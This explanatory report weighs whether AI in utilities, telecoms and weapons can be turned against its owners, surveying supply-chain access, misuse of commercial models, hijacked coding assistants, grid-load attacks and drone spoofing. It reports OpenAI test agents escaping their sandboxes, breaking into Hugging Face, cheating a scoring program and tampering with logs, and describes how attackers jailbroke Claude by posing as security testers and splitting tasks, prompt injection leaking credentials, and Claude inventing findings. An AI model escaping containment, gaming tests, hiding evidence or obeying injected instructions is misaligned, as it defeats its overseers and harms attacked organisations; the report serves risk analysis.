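An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, and many manufacturers monitor and update their inverters over the internet. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters. Such a radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall and switch the inverter off. It could also be a maintenance part that nobody listed. No public evidence shows that anyone has used these devices for sabotage.

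There is better evidence that a manufacturer can disable its own products. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States during a commercial dispute with an American distributor. Accounts differ on whether someone in China sent a command or a regional lock in the software took effect. Either way, the owners lost the use of their equipment, and a government could exploit the same kind of control.

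In 2025, Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, tested a bus made by Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer. It found that Yutong could remotely update the bus's software and diagnose faults, and that this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus. Ruter did not find that Yutong had ever misused the access. Many manufacturers outside China update vehicles in the same way.

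The concern about Chinese suppliers is partly legal. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. It does not mention sabotaging customers' equipment, but a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse a secret order, which is partly why some governments restrict Chinese suppliers. CrowdStrike notes that AI providers in China must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, who might therefore learn a model's weaknesses without planting any. A European utility that rents an American model is still exposed to foreign legal power, because American law lets the government compel cloud companies to hand over customers' data.

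Intruders can also take over an honest supplier's access. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. About 18,000 customers installed an update that carried the company's genuine digital signature. In February 2022, attackers used the management network of the satellite company Viasat to disable customers' modems across Europe, and operators lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. Western governments blamed Russia for the Viasat attack. Neither attack involved AI, but both went through channels that AI vendors also use.

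A utility that rents an AI model from its developer's servers depends on such a channel. The developer can change or withdraw the model at any time, so the version in use today may not be the one the utility tested last month. Downloaded weights stay the same until the utility replaces them. If they run on a computer with no outside connection, their maker also has no remote access to them, whatever the law in its country requires. This removes the danger that Ruter found in the Yutong bus, but a certain date could still trigger a backdoor already in the weights.

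## Have deployed AI systems already been used as weapons?

Hackers have used commercial AI models to break into companies and government agencies, and have used AI coding assistants to attack the people who installed them. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations without an attacker directing them. Nobody has reported that any of these AI systems controlled a pump, a circuit breaker or other physical equipment.

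These cases bear differently on the argument for keeping AI out. A utility can't protect itself from an attacker's AI by having none of its own. A hijacked coding assistant supports the argument better, because the attack depends on software the victim chose to install. An agent that breaks into a company while trying to pass a test is malfunctioning, even if the company sees only an intrusion.

| Case | What happened to the AI | Damage | Who was behind it | Who confirmed it |
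|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage campaign, September 2025 | Repurposed | Data stolen from a handful of about 30 targets | Chinese state group, according to Anthropic | Anthropic alone |
| Theft of AI access, October to November 2026 | Repurposed | Stolen access keys; number of victims unclear | Several groups linked to China, with moderate confidence | Amazon, from its own decoy servers |
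| "exploit_agent", reported November 2026 | Repurposed | Data stolen, apparently from French websites | Russian speakers; no state named | Google, from files on an exposed server |
| Amazon's coding assistant, July 2025 | Compromised | None, according to Amazon | An anonymous hacker | Amazon |
| Nx software packages, August 2025 | Repurposed on the victims' own computers | Over a thousand passwords and keys stolen | Unknown | Nx's developers and several security companies |
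| An AI vendor's test system, 2026 | Compromised | Stolen access keys | Russian-speaking criminal | Anthropic |
| Altered Claude Code settings, 2026 | Compromised | Malware on developers' computers | Suspected North Korean group | Google |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Malfunctioned | Break-ins at Hugging Face, OpenAI and elsewhere | OpenAI's agents, with no attacker directing them | Both companies and two outside research groups |
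| Anthropic's test agents, from April 2026 | Malfunctioned | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic's agents, with no attacker directing them | Anthropic |

### The Claude espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

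Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The hackers got round the training by claiming that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also built software that split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw in a target's systems, writing a program to exploit it and getting in. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but people still chose the targets, decided when to attack and when to use stolen passwords, and approved what to take.

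Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Such errors could be more serious in sabotage than in spying, because a wrong command sent to a plant could set off an alarm rather than just waste the operators' time.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attribution, but it named no victims and published no technical traces in the report, so outsiders have to take its word. Its interests are mixed. The case is embarrassing for a company that promotes its safety work, but it also advertises Claude's capabilities, and Anthropic ends the report by urging security teams to use AI for defence.

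A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a Russian operation that appeared to be the work of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. Its agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, when they did, rewrote it until it went undetected. The group also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. A theft like this could help an attacker prepare adversarial examples, but Anthropic does not say that the group tried to deceive any drones.

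### Stolen access to AI

The best AI models are expensive to use, and developers close the accounts of hackers they catch, so many attackers steal access from paying customers. They look for API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI service and charge it to the company's account. Anthropic points out that a stolen key also hides the attacker, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. One criminal used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

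Google said in November 2026 that thieves had left some victims with more than $100,000 in charges from a single day, and as much as $1 million in total in the worst cases, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Underground shops resell the stolen access.

Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoy servers, which imitate exposed AI services, received requests containing AI agents' working notes. The agents were searching for API keys to steal, testing them and using the ones that worked to pay for more searching, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The notes named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily breached all of them. Amazon linked the campaigns to China partly because the operators wrote in simplified Chinese, used Chinese time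 zones and told the agents to avoid targets in mainland China. Amazon has only moderate confidence in this link, possibly because each of these clues would be easy to fake.

A stolen key would not normally let a thief operate a utility's equipment. It lets the thief use the language model, but the tools that can change a set point are part of the utility's own software. The thief would have to break into that software or log in as an operator to reach them.

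The agents Amazon observed ran on ARTEX, a free program that turns plain-language goals into commands for a team of AI agents. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, but it covered break-ins in general, not stolen AI access specifically. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* lists energy, telecommunications and defence among the sectors attacked, and reports that some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim.

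The examples in the alert involve data and accounts, not industrial equipment. Attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions and also attacked customers of a cloud backup service. The Vanguard USA reports that the backup attack gave them access to more than 2,250 further organisations, while NDTV Profit mentions only attempted sign-ins. How much harm ARTEX has done is unclear from the alert, since Cybernews found that the alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents.

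ARTEX has no AI model of its own. Its users can connect it to Claude or GPT, but the FBI found that they mostly choose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and show no obvious guardrails when a user describes the work as a security test. Attackers would therefore still have other models to use even if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped all misuse of their own. The program's developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

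### Attacks with nobody at the keyboard

In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later it had found one, which it called exploit_agent. This system compares popular web software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes a program to exploit that flaw and runs that program against sites that have not installed the update.

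Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, says the attack involved no human "at any stage of the intrusion". The Google statement he quotes covers only finding and exploiting flaws. Somebody still built the system and supplied its AI accounts. Google's evidence concerned ordinary websites. The method would matter more for infrastructure if attackers used it on industrial software, because plants can take months to install an update.

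These agents also fail. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that spent two weeks trying to steal cloud and AI credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company. It used more than 40 accounts and at one point sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It repeatedly tried to trick Perplexity's servers into fetching internal addresses, but every attempt failed because the company's software checked each address at the moment of connection.

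### Coding assistants turned against their users

Coding assistants are a natural first target for hijackers because they can run commands, they work on computers that store many passwords, and many developers have given them broad permissions.

In July 2025, a hacker slipped an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud data into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon distributed the release through its own channel, much as SolarWinds had distributed malicious updates to its software. Amazon replaced the release and said that a mistake in the added code had prevented that code from running. The hacker told reporters that the aim was to expose poor security. A more careful attacker with the same access could have destroyed a lot of data.

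A month later, someone published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. On computers where the developer had installed an AI assistant such as Claude or Gemini, the malware prompted the assistant to look for files likely to contain passwords or other secrets. The attacker did not alter the assistants, so this was repurposing, but the AI was the victims' own. The malware also collected secrets by ordinary means, and it is unclear how many more the assistants helped it find.

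Some attackers use prompt injection to steal from AI companies. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated test system processed. The system disclosed the credentials it held, including keys for several AI providers. The criminal then used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in four days, but never reached the intended target, a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The theft shows that prompt injection has worked against a commercial system as well as in competitions and laboratories.

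North Korea is the state most clearly suspected of doing this. Help Net Security reports that a suspected North Korean group posed as recruiters to get into cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. It then changed settings files in the companies' code repositories so that starting Claude Code also downloaded malware. This counts as compromise because the attackers altered the software around the model. But the attack did not rely on Claude's intelligence, and any program that runs commands from a settings file when it starts could have served the same purpose.

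Criminals use similar methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that a group it calls UNC6780 hides files in the folders that coding assistants use, where developers are unlikely to notice them. The group then steals and sells credentials for AI tools.

The Amazon case and the vendor's test system come closest to the danger Khlaaf and Milanov worry about, in which an attacker uses words to steer an agent with powerful tools. But a developer's assistant usually has far wider permissions than a plant needs to give its AI, and none of these attackers had to get a command past a separate device that limits the dose.

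### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a test called ExploitGym. It had reduced their safeguards and isolated the agents from the internet, but they got out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

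METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, shared their work on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym problem. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

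The agents reportedly attacked Hugging Face to get information about the test, though accounts differ slightly on what they wanted. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

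This is good evidence of what such agents can do and how poorly a leading company can contain them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. But escaping its owner does not put an agent under anyone else's command. To use these agents as weapons, a foreign state would have had to give them a target, keep them working on it and receive the results. OpenAI and METR both attribute the agents' actions to the test itself.

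The same agents could be very dangerous in hostile hands. A state that stole the model could repurpose it by giving it a target and running it without safeguards. The incident supports a narrower worry, that isolating an agent inside a critical system may fail if the agent is good at finding flaws. An LLM agent with access to a plant's network might find a way out, depending on its skill and tools, whereas a dosing model that can only output a number cannot search for one.

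Hugging Face revealed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked. For several days, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. If agents had broken into a power company during an international crisis, the company might easily have blamed a foreign state.

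The outside check was unusually thorough, though OpenAI set its terms. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise.

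That July, Anthropic disclosed similar failures in which its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Leo Simonovich, an executive at Siemens Energy, wrote in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat the incidents at both companies as near misses. He noted that AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while operators can take months to recover. His company sells to those operators, but the mismatch is real. However, the agents are only known to have compromised technology systems of a kind they had trained on, and nobody has reported that they reached industrial equipment.

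### Why the infrastructure case is missing

None of these incidents involved a state taking over an AI system that ran a power station or a waterworks. Such a case would make the argument for keeping AI out much stronger. In the closest incident, Anthropic reports that criminals who attacked an energy company claimed they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic did not confirm the claim, and nothing in its account suggests that AI controlled the chargers.

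Low adoption could explain most of the gap. As an illustration with invented figures, if one waterworks in a thousand let AI set its chemical doses and hackers attacked 100 waterworks at random, the chance that any of the 100 used AI this way would be about 10%. Even if one did, the hackers might not attack through the AI, because a controller with a factory password might be easier to break into. Coding assistants are on far more computers, and attackers began hijacking them soon after they became popular. If utilities adopt agents as widely, attackers will probably try to hijack those too.

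Some cases could be hidden. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, Amazon sees what reaches its decoys, and Google found exploit_agent because the person running it left a server exposed. None of them would notice an intruder falsifying the readings sent to a dosing model on a plant's own computers. The plant's operators might not notice either, since false readings can look like those from a fouled probe. A state that had gained control of such a model might also save it for a war, as US agencies believe China is doing with its access to American utilities.

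But secrecy is a poor explanation for why no disaster is known. When hackers stopped the pump in Braham, the town's operator found out the same day, and a city's loss of power or safe water would be much harder to hide. So any hidden case is more likely to involve access that hackers haven't used, or a small fault that operators blamed on a probe, than major sabotage.

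## What does AI add to the harm that hacked automation can do?

A hacker who gains access to the controls of an ordinary water plant can already add too much chlorine or stop the pumps. Comparing two plants with the same pipes, pumps and staff shows what AI adds. In the first, operators choose the chlorine set point and a PLC follows it. In the second, a learned model chooses the set point, and an AI agent that reads the maintenance log can change the model's targets. The second plant still has its PLCs, SCADA and passwords, so nearly every attack on the first would also work there. The harm AI adds is the extra harm from attacks that are easier or more damaging at the second plant, minus the harm from any attacks the AI prevents.

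The second plant could be worse off in five main ways. Its AI needs new connections, and outsiders might use the agent's broad permissions. The AI may act faster than operators can follow, and if someone manipulates it, the result may look like a malfunction. If other utilities use the same model, they could all fail at the same time.

Thapa and colleagues sorted 226 sources using fifty questions to try to separate the risks that infrastructure already had from those that AI intensifies or creates. Of these sources, 157 deal with new capabilities for attackers and defenders, and only 23 with how failures spread from one system to another. They call the evidence on spreading failures "sparse" and warn that their counts measure what people have written about, not how often it happens. The review is a useful list of what could go wrong, but it gives little idea of how likely any of it is.

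### New connections

A PLC can keep a chlorine dose steady using only a probe and a pump. A learned model also needs past records to train on, updates when the river changes, and perhaps a supplier's cloud service. An agent depends on still more components. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, points out that every tool, data source and memory store gives an attacker another possible way in.

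AI software can also link systems that have no direct physical connection. Thapa and colleagues describe one chain in which an attacker tampers with a demand forecast, the grid operator's software then runs the wrong power stations, and protective relays disconnect lines in response.

But many utilities connected their plants to the outside world long before they had AI, as the attacks in Ukraine and Minnesota showed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI connection adds a 0.2% yearly chance of a break-in. The total risk might rise from 5% to about 5.2% at a plant with controllers on the open internet, and from 0.02% to about 0.22% at a carefully isolated one. The first plant would reduce its risk far more by taking its controllers off the internet than by removing the AI. At the second, the AI connection would account for about nine-tenths of the risk.

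If the AI only forecasts or advises, a utility can avoid most of this risk by sending it readings over a one-way link that lets nothing back in. That doesn't work for a cloud model that controls equipment, because the utility has to let its commands in.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a trusted program that someone tricks into using permissions they don't have themselves. The problem is older than AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that was allowed to write to a protected folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to write some output to the company's billing file, which was in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the file.

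Users could mislead the compiler only through the few things they could specify, such as a file name. An AI agent accepts requests in ordinary language, so there are many more ways to mislead it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no right to delete the logs, but the agent does, and it deletes them.

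In another of the Directorate's examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by an AI agent that handles purchasing, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. In the records, this looks like a trusted agent's normal work, so it takes longer to discover. Both examples are invented, but the criminal who got an AI vendor's test system to reveal its keys did something similar to a real company.

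An intruder who is already in a plant's control network hardly needs an AI system to act for them, because some controllers accept changes from anyone who can communicate with them. An intruder who uses stolen passwords also leaves records that look legitimate, whether or not AI is involved.

The deputy is much more useful to an outsider who can reach only a document, and this is the clearest case of AI giving an attacker something new. Someone with a contractor's password for the maintenance log could mislead a human planner at the conventional plant, but might be able to stop a pump at the AI plant.

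Checking the requester's permissions would have protected the firewall logs, but it would not stop an instruction hidden in a repair note. The operator who asked the agent to plan the day's work is allowed to stop a pump, so a hidden instruction to stop one would pass the check.

### Faster than operators can follow

Thapa and colleagues warn that AI can carry out decisions before people have time to check them. They contrast this with physical failures, which they say spread over hours and leave operators time to respond. They cite Dubber and Lazar's paper for this contrast, but that paper is mainly about attackers' AI agents, not AI that utilities run.

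The contrast is misleading for power grids, where conventional failures can already happen too fast for operators to respond. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) describes the automatic equipment that protects a grid. Relays disconnect overloaded lines and endangered generators. If the whole grid is short of power, other devices cut off preselected groups of customers, avoiding hospitals. Engineers call this load shedding. Some British batteries begin to respond to a disturbance within half a second, according to *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025).

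AI adds speed mainly where people used to make the decisions. At Hwaseong, the AI adjusts treatment within minutes, much sooner than operators used to. A false reading can therefore reach the dosing pump sooner, perhaps without anyone looking at it. But many waterworks store treated water before sending it to customers, which gives staff some time to catch a bad dose.

Predictability may matter more than speed. Engineers can calculate in advance how long a relay will tolerate an overload, but a learned controller may respond to an unusual situation in an untested way. Thapa and colleagues suggest that several AI protection systems could make a disturbance worse by reacting to one another. Conventional relays can do this too, since the power from each line they disconnect shifts to the remaining lines.

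### Attacks that look like faults

Stuxnet hid its sabotage by replaying normal readings, so attackers can deceive operators even when a system has no AI. But AI can make operators less likely to suspect an attack. Suppose attackers cause one strange dosing decision at a plant every hundred years, and a conventional controller makes one a year by accident. About 1 in 100 strange decisions is then an attack. If a learned model replaces the controller and makes ten a year by accident, the proportion falls to about 1 in 1,000, and busy operators have good reason to blame the model.

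Attacks on AI can also leave less evidence. An engineer can detect any change to the program in a PLC by comparing it with a stored copy. But an attacker can mislead an AI agent with a document and leave the agent's own files unchanged. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a compromised agent can leak data or disable defences "while appearing to function normally".

Operators who find a wrong dose can set the pump by hand even if they don't know the cause. The disguise therefore mainly lets an attack last longer, or happen again once they turn the AI back on.

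### One model in fifty utilities

Suppose each of 50 utilities has a 1% chance per year that an attacker will compromise its AI. The expected number of victims is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year, whether the utilities use 50 unrelated models or all share one.

The chance of many failing together is very different. If the compromises are independent, the probability that ten or more utilities fall in the same year is

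Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(50−*k*), for *k* from 10 to 50,

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* utilities out of 50. This comes to about 7 in 100 billion. If the utilities share one model, and whatever defeats it at one utility defeats it at all of them, the probability is 1%.

The damage could also grow faster than the number of victims. A town without water can borrow tankers and engineers from its neighbours, but not if they have lost their water too. Suppose for simplicity that the loss is proportional to *X*², where *X* is the number of utilities hit. With independent models, the average of *X*² is the variance of *X* plus the square of its mean, or 0.495 + 0.25 = 0.745. With one shared model, it is 0.01 × 50² = 25, about 34 times as much.

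| Arrangement | Chance of any victim in a year | Chance of ten or more | Expected loss, relative to separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 separate models | 39% | 7 in 100 billion | 1 |
| 5 models, each at 10 utilities | 4.9% | 4.9% | 7 |
| 1 shared model | 1% | 1% | 34 |

The shared model has the highest expected loss but also the best chance of a year without any incident. A regulator who judged it by a few years without incidents could easily mistake it for the safest choice.

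These figures assume that the shared model is as easy to compromise as each separate one. One large supplier can probably afford better security than each of fifty small utilities, but it would have to cut the yearly chance of compromise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400 to match the expected loss from separate models. If the loss grew only in proportion to the number of victims, sharing a model would not raise the expected loss.

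The calculation also assumes that one attack works everywhere. A false reading affects one plant, and text inserted into one utility's maintenance log reaches only that utility's agent. But a malicious update, or a backdoor set to trigger on a certain date, could affect all of a vendor's customers on the same day.

*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, notes that only a handful of companies build the large models that other sectors depend on, so one flaw could spread widely. This supports the idea that a flaw could reach utilities through a shared model, but the paper gives no case of that happening.

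Conventional automation has the same weakness, as the July 2026 attacks on one manufacturer's controllers showed. Thapa and colleagues accept that shared models are "not a wholly new class" of dependency, though they expect AI to concentrate that dependency. At present, a compromised language model shared by many utilities would give most of them only bad advice. K-water's 43 plants are the obvious exception, but it is unclear how much of their software is identical.

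### When demand moves together

On a power grid, many small disturbances at the same moment can do far more damage than the same disturbances spread over a day. Generators have to match demand continuously. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the grid's frequency drops. The stored energy, *E*, depends on the square of the speed, and the frequency, *f*, therefore begins to change at a rate of

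d*f*/d*t* = −*f* × Δ*P* / (2*E*)

where Δ*P* is the shortage of power. Maksud and Lakshminarayana report that the British grid operator aims to keep *E* above 96 gigajoules. At that level, a sudden shortage of 1 gigawatt would start the frequency falling by about 0.26 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would fall from the normal 50 hertz to 48.8, where load shedding begins, in less than five seconds. In reality, generators and batteries respond and slow the fall.

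Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated an attacker who had hacked internet-connected appliances such as air conditioners and water heaters and switched them all on at once. In a small model of the western American grid, a 30% rise in demand shut down every generator. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise overloaded some lines. As those lines disconnected, others overloaded, until 263 had failed and 86% of demand was unmet. The attacker would have needed about 210,000 air conditioners, or one in each of 1.5% of Polish households, but would not have needed AI or access to SCADA.

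These results were probably too pessimistic, because the simulations left out much of the grid's protection. Huang and colleagues included these protections in a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes. Load shedding took effect before the generators began to disconnect, and relays tolerated some overloads for a time. The earlier attacks caused no blackout in this model. Stronger attacks, using more than 8 million air conditioners, sometimes split the grid into separate islands or cut off some customers, but the grid did not collapse.

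Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, later found a way round some of this protection by choosing where to attack. On a 39-node model of the New England grid, attacks spread evenly across the grid rarely worked. Attacks on three neighbouring nodes could work much better, because load shedding cut demand evenly everywhere while the shortage was local. But only five or six of the 9,139 possible sets of three nodes gave the attacker a reasonable chance, and the best targets changed with conditions on the grid. A larger grid might also behave differently. Huang and colleagues' results are therefore the better guide to crude attacks, but a well-informed state could be more dangerous than those results suggest.

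Maksud and Lakshminarayana studied how large an attack would have to be to matter in Britain. They used the grid operator's model, with a demand of about 40,000 megawatts, and simulated the attack by adding demand near London.

| Lowest frequency | Meaning | Sudden extra demand needed, without batteries | With 500 MW of batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz | Edge of the normal range | 660 MW | 881 MW |
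| 49.5 Hz | Legal limit | 900 MW | 1,174 MW |
| 48.8 Hz | Automatic load shedding | 1,027 MW | 1,541 MW |

Without batteries, a 2.6% increase in demand was enough to make the grid cut off customers. Britain already uses batteries for this purpose, so the last column is probably more realistic. The simulation also assumed that the attacker already controlled the appliances, and gaining that control would be a large part of the work. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor's follow-up paper, offers a defence that uses existing equipment. Operators can set each power station's output so that a sudden change in demand would not immediately overload any line.

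If one AI system controlled the heating or car charging of a million homes, an attacker who compromised it would control all of those appliances at once. An attacker could do the same by compromising a conventional server with the same control, so the AI adds risk only if it is easier to compromise, or if companies would not have connected so many appliances without it.

### Renting the demand

An attacker who wants to manipulate electricity demand might be able to rent computing capacity in a data centre instead of hacking appliances. Training a large AI model can make a computer's power use rise and fall regularly. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) found that ordinary training alone could cause power swings across a wide area of a grid.

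Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rented Oscillations*, considered an attacker who rents many machines under false names and makes their power use rise and fall together. In their model of a data centre, based on measurements of real hardware, the site's demand swung by 58% of its average when all the AI work followed a single rhythm, by 29% when three large jobs had similar rhythms by chance, and by 12% when the jobs had many different rhythms. In simulations, swings of several megawatts pushed generators' control systems to their limits, which made the disturbance worse.

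The real test had a much less dramatic result. With permission, the researchers varied the load on a small share of one of the world's twenty most powerful supercomputers, which reportedly had batteries and flywheels to smooth its demand. The voltage moved by 0.2 volts in a laboratory about a kilometre away on the same substation. The test shows that varying a computer's load can affect the voltage outside its building, but it doesn't show that this can endanger a grid.

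*Bit2Watt* (2026) proposes a version with much faster fluctuations, meant to disturb nearby power electronics. Alexakis and colleagues point out that a data centre's own equipment largely absorbs such fluctuations.

The data centre's managers would have trouble recognising the slower attack, because each rented job looks like ordinary, inefficient training. They can still identify the jobs responsible by measuring the site's power use, then change the timing of those jobs so that the swings cancel out, with some loss of speed. Keeping AI out of power companies would not prevent this attack, because the AI belongs to one of their customers.

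### Two scenarios

Thapa and colleagues illustrate their argument with an invented attack on a grid operator. The attacker tampers with the documents an AI assistant draws on, so the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a human operator under time pressure accepts it. The two scenarios below, also invented, apply the same idea to water and communications.

In a hypothetical scenario, twelve small towns use one supplier's AI assistant for advice on disinfecting their water. An attacker breaks into the supplier's library of procedures and changes one so that the assistant treats low chlorine readings after heavy rain as a probe fault. When a storm comes and the chlorine is too low, the assistant tells all twelve towns to ignore the readings.

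Without the assistant, the attacker would have had to break into twelve plants or deceive twelve sets of operators. Operators who test the water by hand will find the problem, but those who trust the advice might send out poorly disinfected water until their next laboratory result. Storms do foul probes, so perhaps nobody will suspect an attack until two towns compare their experiences. Once one of them reports the problem, the supplier can correct the advice for all twelve plants at once.

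In one hypothetical scenario, a telephone company uses an AI agent to read fault reports and change the settings of network equipment. An attacker files a report containing a hidden instruction, and the agent makes a change that stops calls across the country, including emergency calls. The change also cuts the connections that engineers would use to reverse it, so they have to drive to the equipment.

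A human engineer would probably have ignored the instruction, but a similar outage has happened without AI or an attacker. In July 2022, a mistake during an upgrade cut off more than 12 million customers of the Canadian company Rogers for about a day, disrupted emergency calls and left the company's own engineers struggling to reach the network. In the scenario, AI lets anyone who can file a fault report cause such an outage, though it does not make the worst outage any bigger.

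## Can an enemy turn military AI systems?

An army at war has an enemy trying to interfere with its equipment every day, whereas a telephone company can go years without a serious attack. That enemy could "turn" a weapon in four ways: disable it, capture it, direct it to the wrong place or target, or make it attack its own side. The last is by far the worst for the owner, but there is less evidence for it than for the others.

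| Outcome | Best public evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Jamming of drones and guided shells in Ukraine | Strong; both sides do it constantly |
| Captured | American RQ-170 drone that came down in Iran in 2011 | Iran had the drone, but the two governments disagree about how |
| Misdirected | False navigation signals in a 2012 test and in Ukraine | Strong for navigation; mostly tests for AI that recognises targets |
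| Made to attack its own side | American Patriot missiles that hit two friendly aircraft in 2003 | Malfunction and human error; no confirmed case of an enemy causing it |

### Jammed and misled drones

Most military drones rely on a radio link to their pilot and on signals from navigation satellites. A jammer drowns out either one with noise, while a spoofer imitates the satellite signals. The drone's receiver works out its position from the arrival times of several satellite signals. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a very small false delay can produce a large position error.

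In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a small hovering helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico, from more than half a kilometre away. The drone's navigation system calculated that it was rising, so it descended, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. The team had permission, knew where the drone was, and forged the unencrypted signals that civilian receivers use. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which an enemy can jam but cannot easily forge.

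Iran claims to have done something similar to a much more advanced drone, the RQ-170, a secret American surveillance aircraft that it displayed largely intact in December 2011. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the radio link, which made the drone switch to autopilot, and then fed it false positions until it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither side has published enough evidence to show which account is right, and the Texas test can't show it either because it used a civilian receiver.

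Intercepting a drone's signals is easier than controlling the drone. In 2009, American forces found that militants in Iraq had been recording unencrypted video from Predator drones, but there was no sign that the militants could steer one.

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence. In 2023 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, largely to Russian electronic warfare. The defence analyst Dan Patt told the US Congress in 2024 that American satellite-guided Excalibur shells hit about 70% of their targets when Ukraine first used them, and 6% a few weeks later. Ukraine has in turn used false satellite signals to misdirect Russian long-range drones, some of which have strayed into Belarus, but this falls short of making them attack the side that launched them.

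### Drones that steer themselves

None of those attacks depended on the victim using AI. They are a reason to use more of it, because a drone that can steer itself has no radio link for the enemy to hijack. Fibre-optic cable also avoids jamming and keeps a human pilot, but it limits the drone's range.

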